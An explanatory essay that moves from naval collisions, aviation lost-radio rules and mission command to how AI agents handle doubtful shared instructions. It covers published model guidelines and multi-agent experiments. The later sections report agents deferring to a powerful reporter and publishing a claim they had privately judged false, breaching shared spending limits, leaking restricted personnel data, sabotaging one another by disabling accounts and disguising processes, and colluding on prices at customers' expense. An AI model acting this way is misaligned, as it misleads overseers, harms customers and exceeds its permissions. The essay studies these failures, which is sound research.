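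Markham had written permission to deviate. Shortly before the fleet sailed, Tryon had told officers in a memorandum that if obeying an order literally would cause a collision with a friendly ship, they should avoid the danger and still try to achieve the order's purpose. The court martial attributed the collision to Tryon's order. It regretted that Markham had not signalled his doubts, but held that blaming him for obeying a commander who was present would be "fatal to the interests of the service". The Admiralty later added that Markham's belief about *Victoria*'s path had no justification and that he should have acted sooner, so the two judgements together left officers without clear guidance for the next doubtful order.

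### Honda Point, 1923

On the evening of 8 September 1923, fourteen American destroyers were travelling down the coast of California at 20 knots in a single column. Captain Edward Watson commanded the squadron from the leading ship, *Delphy*. Its captain, Donald Hunter, was estimating their position from speed, course and time. A radio station on shore took bearings that placed *Delphy* further north than Hunter thought. Radio bearings were new, and he trusted his own estimate. The ships could have slowed down to check the depth of the water, but Watson wanted a fast passage.

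At nine o'clock, *Delphy* turned east, towards what its officers believed was the Santa Barbara Channel. The ships behind it followed. About five minutes later, *Delphy* ran onto the rocks at Honda Point in darkness and fog. Six other destroyers were also wrecked, and 23 men died.

The signal was the leader's own movement, so nobody in the column had to interpret an ambiguous order. Following it meant keeping station on the ship ahead. The evidence against the turn came from the shore and went to the officers least inclined to believe it. The issuer had in effect asked where the squadron was, received a useful answer and disregarded it. The captains behind could have questioned the turn by radio or signal lamp, but that would have helped only if Watson or Hunter had been willing to reconsider.

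The ships that escaped did so mostly because they had more warning. At 20 knots, a destroyer a few hundred yards behind another reaches the same spot about half a minute later. *S. P. Lee*, next in line, saw *Delphy* stop and turned left, but hit the coast. *Young* struck and capsized before it could turn. *Woodbury* turned right and *Nicholas* turned left, and both hit rocks. *Farragut* backed off with light damage, *Fuller* was wrecked, and *Percival* and *Somers* narrowly got clear. *Chauncey* went aground while trying to help the men on *Young*. The last four, *Kennedy*, *Paul Hamilton*, *Stoddert* and *Thompson*, turned away from the coast unharmed.

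Leaving the column was therefore not enough to keep a ship safe. The captains near the front deviated after the evidence was unmistakable, but they didn't know where the rocks were, and three of them steered onto other rocks. Those further back had time to learn from the wrecks ahead. A captain who doubted the turn at nine o'clock and held his course south would have been in open water, and the ships behind him might have followed. He would also have risked losing contact with the squadron in fog because of what might have been his own error.

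The length of the column was no evidence that the turn was right. If ten ships follow a leader and each is only following the ship ahead, they represent one opinion. The Navy nevertheless held that captains remained responsible for their own ships in formation, and it court-martialled eleven officers. The courts convicted Watson and Hunter and acquitted most of the others.

### What the accidents leave out

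Three accidents chosen because they bear on this question can't show how often following is right. On their own, *Victoria* and Honda Point might suggest that people follow too readily, and Überlingen that they should never depart from a coordinated instruction. Inquiries investigate disasters, and rarely examine cases where an officer doubted an order and arrived safely, whether by obeying it or by departing from it. For example, few people remember the turn that Tryon cancelled in 1890, because nothing happened.

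The food bank numbers show how misleading such a record could be. Suppose Ana and Ben always follow the text, and an inspector investigates only the evenings when a stall opens under an unsafe ceiling. Over a thousand evenings, the inspector will find the 80 on which Ana ignored a correct warning but not the 90 on which she ignored a false one, so every ignored warning in the record will have been correct.

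The inquiries are more useful for showing how a signal, a doubt and a response were related. They can also help designers decide in advance what people should do when contact fails, a problem that aviation and armies have addressed very differently.

### Keeping a silent aircraft predictable

In the United States, the regulation 14 CFR 91.185 covers pilots who lose two-way radio contact while flying under instrument rules. If the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, the pilot should stay in clear weather and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the regulation sets the route, altitude and approach time.

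The pilot takes the first of these routes that applies:

1. the route in the last clearance from air traffic control, or, if controllers were steering the aircraft by radar, a direct path to the point or route they were steering it towards;
2. the route that controllers had said to expect;
3. the route in the flight plan.

On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one controllers had said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight there. A pilot last assigned 6,000 feet, and not told to expect another altitude, climbs to 8,000 where that is the minimum and returns to 6,000 once the minimum falls to 4,000. The regulation also sets when to begin the approach, using the time controllers had given for a further clearance or, if they gave none, the arrival time estimated from the flight plan. The pilot can set transponder code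 7600 to show controllers that the radio has failed.

These rules work because they rely almost entirely on facts that the pilot and controller both already have. The controller knows the last clearance, the flight plan and the published minimum altitudes, so he can work out where the silent aircraft will go and keep others out of its way. A pilot might know a shorter route or a smoother altitude, but the controller couldn't predict that the pilot would choose it.

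Pilots may depart from the rules in an emergency, and US guidance expects them to use good judgement in situations the regulation doesn't foresee. For example, a pilot whose engine is failing should not fly on for an hour just to follow the flight plan. When a pilot departs from the rules, controllers have to clear a much larger space, because they can see the aircraft on radar but can no longer be sure where it will turn.

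### Serving the commander's intent

Armies often expect orders to go out of date. Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide much of how to do it. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and the US Army and many others have adopted it. Its central element is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. Under US Army doctrine, subordinates should use initiative within that intent when they have no orders, when their orders no longer fit the situation, or when an unforeseen threat or opportunity appears.

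Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy vehicles can't reach a town. The radio fails, and the company sees the vehicles crossing at a ford a mile upstream. A captain who knows only the order stays at the bridge, but one who also knows its purpose can see that holding the bridge no longer protects the town and that he should move to the ford.

He can't tell from it what the neighbouring company will do. That company may also see the ford and move there, leaving the bridge open, or its artillery may be about to fire on the ford because it expects no friendly troops there. Mission command therefore depends on subordinates who have trained together and understand the same intent, so that each can guess how the others will adapt. Commanders also fix some things that subordinates shouldn't change on their own initiative, such as the boundaries between units and the areas where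 they may fire.

Tryon's fleet had only half of this arrangement. He wanted captains to think for themselves, and had developed a system in which they followed the flagship's movements with few signals. His memorandum about collisions put the purpose of an order above its wording, as a modern manual on mission command might. But he habitually kept his intentions to himself so that his officers would learn to cope with the unexpected. Markham was therefore unsure of the purpose of the turn, even though he had permission to put that purpose above the wording of the order.

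### Which task suits which answer

Predictability matters most when people must coordinate their movements with someone they can't consult, there are several reasonable options, and an unexpected action could be fatal even if it is sensible. Crews flying in cloud face all three conditions. TCAS advisories are an extreme case, because crews have only seconds to act and a manoeuvre that would have worked fails if the other aircraft makes it too.

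Adaptation suits tasks where conditions change faster than the issuer can send new orders, members see things the issuer can't, and one member can change plans without seriously disrupting the others. A scattered army can often absorb a company that turns up in the wrong place, but a single error may cause two aircraft at the same altitude to collide. Adaptation also needs a purpose that makes one replacement the clear choice, as the food bank's does when the school is the only other building.

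Whoever writes the instruction can combine the two answers by fixing the movements that others depend on and leaving the rest to judgement. The food bank's organiser could write, "Church hall at six. If either of you thinks it's unsafe, don't open it. Both go to the school at seven if there's no stall at the hall by then." Ana could respond to the lorry by keeping the food in the van, and Ben, who has no warning, could tell from the missing stall that he should meet her at the school at seven.

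## How do AI agents treat shared instructions they have reason to doubt?

An organiser who writes a fallback into the text decides in advance what Ana and Ben should do when nobody can answer their questions. Companies that build AI models have to do this on a much larger scale. A model may be following instructions from someone who left hours ago, alongside other agents that received the same instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

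### What developers tell their models

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. It calls a business or developer that builds on Claude an *operator*, and tells Claude to assume that the operator is not taking part in the conversation unless the context suggests otherwise. So Claude should normally expect to be in Ana's position, with an instruction from someone who isn't there to explain it.

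If an instruction looks odd, Claude should generally give the operator the benefit of the doubt, as a new employee would. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, even if customers ask. An employee would probably guess that the airline didn't want to appear to be predicting delays, even though the instruction might seem to withhold useful information. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

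Ana should also follow the instruction more readily in the mild version than in the harmful one, but for a different reason. Claude follows the airline's instruction because there is probably a good reason for it. Ana should go to the hall in the mild version because Ben will be there, even if she is certain that the organiser made a mistake.

When Claude has serious doubts, Anthropic wants it to choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to continue. It should do this before starting the task if possible, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway. Anthropic advises caution about acting alone because Claude may not know the wider situation, often can't check its evidence or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deception. Claude can also talk itself into an unusual action through a series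 of plausible steps, and it may repeat the same error across many conversations.

For a member of a group, following a doubtful instruction can be more cautious than declining. In the mild version, if Ben goes to the hall, joining him is better than staying at home whether or not the hall is the right place, so even someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would go.

Anthropic treats requests to stop separately. Claude should comply if a request to pause or stop really comes from Anthropic, though it can openly disagree. Anthropic reasons that stopping is rarely harmful and that people need to be able to stop a model. Claude can also be less wary of unverified requests for more caution than of unverified requests for less. Obeying a false request to be careful usually does little damage when only one assistant is involved, but it can do more when a task depends on several.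 For example, if a stall needs both volunteers, a prankster can close it by texting only Ana to stay at home.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, and then users'. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

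Under the October 2025 version, an instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later message of the same rank replaces it, or if the model suspects it is mistaken. The model should typically ignore such instructions. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

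### Rules for a single recipient

These rules make sense for an assistant that nobody else has to match, but they can split a group when each member applies them separately. Suppose Ana and Ben are AI agents following OpenAI's rules. Ana sees the lorry, suspects that the instruction is mistaken and ignores it. Ben hasn't seen the lorry, so the instruction still applies to him, and the two end up in different places even though both followed the rules.

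The rule about later messages has the same weakness. Suppose the organiser sends a correction, "school, not church hall", and only Ana receives it. The correction replaces the first instruction for her but not for Ben. Ana's acting on it helps in the harmful version, where it keeps the stall shut, but not in the mild one, as with any answer that reaches only her.

When Claude directs copies of itself, Anthropic says that the model assigning the work, called an *orchestrator*, acts as the operator or user for the copies that carry it out, called *subagents*. The subagents should treat the orchestrator's instructions much as they would a person's. The orchestrator should treat what they send back as information, and it doesn't have to obey any instructions in it. The orchestrator is therefore the issuer, and a subagent's warning can change the orchestrator's mind only if the orchestrator finds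 it convincing.

Anthropic's advice to think in terms of policies comes closer to Ana's problem. Since many people may send Claude the same message, it should imagine a thousand of them and choose the response that works best across the group. If a thousand people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Ana's case differs because one person sends a message to many members, and each member's best response depends on what the others have seen and will do.

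Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a rule for how an agent should treat a shared instruction it has reason to doubt. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, but doesn't say how one agent in a group should use evidence that the others lack. Anthropic acknowledges that settings with several models and automated systems raise special difficulties, and expects to give Claude more detailed guidance on them.

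### What the experiments allow

Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Two papers report how agents behaved in tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests on groups of Claude models only. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, put models from seven other companies, none of them Claude, into simulated office jobs, using ten models for each job.

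None of the experiments described here tests Ana's problem, in which several agents have the same instruction, one has evidence against it, and nobody can ask about it. The table shows what each experiment allows. The last row is the game from the first section in which Alice signals to Bob with a light.

| Experiment | Communication | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group vote | Four agents discuss, then vote | The option that the shared facts favour |
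| Four scouts | One agent reads scripted reports | One scout's reports |
| Service outage | One reviewer can contact the reporter, at a cost in time | The reporter's explanation |
| Personnel request | A specialist can question the agent that passed on the request | Whether the requester may see the answer |
| Customer discount | Agents pass records along and can ask for approval | Whether anyone has approved the discount |
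| Software migration | Agents can leave each other messages | Each agent has a different instruction |
| Light game | Only through the light, unless Alice pays to remove the wall | How the partner reads the signal |

The experiments can still help distinguish three ways an agent might go along with something false. The agent may never look for contrary evidence, may have such evidence but not tell the others, or may have it and follow anyway. Following anyway is sometimes right, as it is for Ana in the mild version. But in most of these experiments the agent had no partner to match, so it gained nothing by being wrong together with someone else.

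### Not looking

In the outage experiment, a payment system failed for 47 minutes because an internal update cut its database connections from 200 to 20. One agent, the reporter, wrongly blamed an outside supplier. Another agent, the reviewer, could read up to two records before publishing an official explanation. The reviewer also recorded its assessment privately before and after investigating, so the researchers could compare what it concluded with what it published.

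Ma and colleagues ran this 480 times and varied who the reporter was. In a quarter of the runs, the reporter was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. In the rest, the reporter was a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. The false claim had the same wording every time.

| | Vice-president with power | Intern |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the reviewer opened a relevant record | 94 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
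| Private conclusion wrong after opening one | 18% | 21% |
| Published the false claim about the supplier | 20% | 1.7% |
| Published against its private conclusion | 2 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

Reviewers opened 140 records in total when the claim came from the vice-president, 21% to 23% fewer than the 178 to 182 opened in each of the other conditions. Reviewers that looked at the records reached the wrong conclusion about equally often whoever had made the claim. Of the 24 that repeated the vice-president's false claim, 23 had opened no relevant record. The vice-president's position therefore mainly affected whether reviewers checked, and had little visible effect on how they read the evidence.

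Across the four conditions, all 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record reached the wrong conclusion, compared with 18.5% of the other 438. Opening a record may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers chose whether to look, and those that did may also have been more careful in other ways.

It is less clear why they didn't look. They may have trusted the vice-president more, but the experiment also penalised checking more heavily in that condition. Opening a restricted record always took 20 of the 30 simulated minutes allowed for the whole report, and it also added a point of "career risk" when the reporter had power over the reviewer. An agent that looked less may have been responding to these penalties rather than deferring to the vice-president's judgement.

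A smaller experiment with 48 runs tested the reporter's title and its power over reviewers separately. Reviewers were wrong in 54% of runs when the reporter controlled their staffing and ratings, and in 29% when it didn't. Calling the reporter a vice-president instead of an engineer slightly reduced errors. This suggests that power matters more than rank. However, the difference between 54% and 29% could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen two of the three models because they had been susceptible in the main study.

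Some models were also much more susceptible than others. Four of the ten never published the vice-president's false claim, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning published it in two-thirds of its runs. A manager who measured only speed might not notice the problem, because reviewers finished fastest and missed the fewest deadlines when the vice-president made the claim.

An agent may also fail to check what other agents have done. In another of the experiments, five service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but the employee handbook limited the total to $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the payments added up to more than $40, although each was within the agent's own limit.

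In about two-thirds of the runs that went over the limit, the agent whose payment broke it could already see how much the others had paid. Only one agent in eight had searched the policy, and only one of the 48 explicitly acknowledged the limit. The shared rule was correct and available to all of them, but they broke it because each handled its own ticket without considering its payment together with the others.

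An agent can also find out more by asking. In the personnel experiment, an assistant passed an employee's harmless planning question to a specialist in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read a colleague's whole record, but the employee was allowed to see only the public parts. The specialist could have learned the employee's identity and permissions by asking the assistant.

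In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received restricted information. Specialists used the question channel in only six runs, always after reading the record. They asked about things like which financial year applied, never about what the employee was allowed to see. The researchers had deliberately made leaks likely by telling specialists to give complete answers and trust the assistant. Even so, the result shows that telling agents to ask when they are unsure helps only if they notice a reason to be unsure.

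Whether Ana is wrong not to check depends on what she could do with the answer. In the mild version, checking the hall is useless. Checking the records was much more useful for the outage reviewer, who had no partner and could publish the right explanation.

### Having evidence but keeping it from the group

Anthropic tested what happens when agents can talk but have different facts. Groups of four discussed a decision, such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted for one of two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members had further facts that, taken together, favoured the right one. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

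In 400 trials per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence when one agent had all of it.

If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, the right option would have won a majority of at least three votes 31% of the time. Most models therefore did about as well as chance or worse, even though their groups had all the information they needed and could discuss it.

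These scores don't show exactly where the discussions failed. An agent might not realise that its fact is important, might mention it once and drop it when the others disagree, or might argue well and lose the vote. Anthropic compares the results with research on people, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. People either never mention the facts that only they have, or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

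This matters for Ana's phone call to Ben, because our estimate of its value assumed that both would report what they had seen and give each report its proper weight. If Ana hears that Ben is already on his way and decides that the lorry isn't worth mentioning, the call achieves nothing. It would help if Ana asked Ben what he has seen before discussing the plan, because he would then have to answer before he knows whether she agrees.

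Doubts can also disappear as agents pass information along. In the discount experiment by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager said in a meeting that an 18% discount seemed reasonable. Only a pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee. Six agents turned the discussion into summaries, sales records, forecasts and an email to the customer.

The first summary left out the manager's tentative wording in 137 of the 146 cases the researchers assessed. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or sent it for approval. Other agents caught many mistakes before the email went out, most often the sales agent that decided whether to send it.

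In 50 runs, an agent had to combine two records that disagreed about the status of the discount. No agent pointed out the contradiction, though each could have. In 41 runs, the agent adopted the version that sounded more definite, so anyone reading its output would see only a settled answer.

The researchers also tried requiring agents to check the status with the person responsible for approvals. They did so in 29 of 30 runs, but seven of the final emails were still wrong, compared with nine of 30 in the standard version. An answer could arrive after some of the records existed, and agents didn't always correct those records.

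### Having evidence and following anyway

In the outage experiment, reviewing agents published an explanation that contradicted their private conclusion in only three of 480 runs, even though publishing a correction took ten minutes and added two points of career risk when the reporter had power.

This doesn't mean that an agent in Ana's place would break with Ben. The reviewer's only gain from agreeing with the vice-president was avoiding those costs, and no third agent was relying on it to repeat the claim. The experiment also tested whether an agent would state something it had concluded was false, whereas Ana can go to the hall without claiming that it is the right building. In the mild version, she helps the team by going.

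Agents may also follow a false report because they don't recognise the evidence against it. Anthropic had one agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could in principle find out by noticing when one report contradicted the others.

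Newer models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The reports already contained the evidence, so a weaker model would only have needed to compare them and remember which scout had been wrong before.

Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would solve one problem but make the other worse. An agent that distrusts any report that differs from the rest will catch the lying scout more often, but it will also dismiss the member of a hidden-profile group who has the decisive fact. In both cases, one source disagrees with the others, and the agent has to consider why, for instance by asking whether that source has been wrong before or could have seen something the rest couldn't.

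People have built institutions that help with this. Anthropic mentions reputation, which discourages lying, and courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no comparable record of one another. Ben has worked with Ana for years and knows whether she often raises false alarms about parked lorries, but an AI agent may be working with its partner for the first time and may not remember that partner next week.

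### When another agent seems to be in the way

A member who departs from an instruction may also have to deal with how the others react. In the migration experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. These instructions conflicted, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. This resembles Ana and Ben receiving different texts and each assuming there is only one.

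The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's. They often considered the simpler explanation, that someone had given them incompatible instructions, much later or not at all.

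In 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, though in some runs one agent first locked the others out and then reversed this. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, however, most runs ended by force or were not settled within the four hours. In many of the truces, agents left messages explaining the conflict, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

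Suppose Ana sees the lorry and doesn't come. If Ben can't reach her, he has to decide whether she had evidence, received a different text or just let him down. An agent that assumes the worst may exclude her from the next job, and the group would then lose her evidence. The original instruction could help by naming likely innocent explanations, for example by saying that a member who finds the hall unsafe may stay away.

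Agents can also avoid such conflicts by depending less on each other. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 changed the same files and often abandoned conflicting work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of the changes they proposed, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of its changes. In some groups, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest, but this made little difference.

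When agents keep to separate files, one that doubts the shared instruction can do less damage, because it can change its own part without disrupting anyone else's. Ana and Ben can't work independently like this, because one has the food and the other has the tables.

### When the members are copies

If Ana and Ben are copies of one AI model, each might expect to predict the other easily. Anthropic found that copies in similar circumstances often make the same choice, even with thousands of alternatives. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently named a branch of their software project "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

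These examples are striking, but they don't measure how often copies agree. Even in the first, two agents picked at random had only a 35% chance of both having used that name. That is remarkably high when they could have chosen almost any name, but too low to rely on for meeting someone. Ana and Ben have only two buildings to choose from, so copies might match much more often, but only if they also have similar evidence, which they don't if only one has seen a lorry.

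An agent can also make a mistake by assuming that a copy of itself will think the same way. GPT-5.2 did worse in the light game when told that its partner was an identical copy.

Making similar choices helps agents when they need to do the same thing, but hurts when their actions need to differ. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its own work through by sending requests more often, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. This might have worked for one agent, but it failed because they all did it.

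In a pricing game, similarity helped the agents at their customers' expense. Three to eight sellers with the same costs each tried to maximise their own profit. They soon agreed on minimum prices when they could talk privately. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, without anyone discussing or issuing a plan.

Copies may also share blind spots. If ten of them read the organiser's text and none sees a problem, their agreement may be little better evidence than one copy's opinion, as with the destroyers that followed *Delphy*. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

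People who tried to seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic hopes Claude can help preserve this safeguard, and wants it to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse in the same way. But soldiers each have their own conscience, so some may refuse even if most obey, while copies of Claude with the same information could nearly all refuse or nearly all comply. With copies, the safeguard depends much more heavily on a single judgement being right.

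In the harmful version, similarity is useful if all ten volunteers are indispensable and each stays at home after a warning. If they receive warnings independently, false ones keep the stall shut on 65% of the safe evenings, and this plan is worth 3.1. If the volunteers are copies that always notice the same things, false warnings keep it shut on only 10% of the safe evenings, and the plan is worth 7.70.

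But similarity does harm if any six of the ten can open the stall. That plan was worth 8.97 with independent warnings, but it is again worth 7.70 with copies that always notice the same things, because there is nobody to outvote them. Having similar members can therefore help a group that lets any one member stop the work, but a group that relies on a majority to catch mistakes needs members who notice different things.
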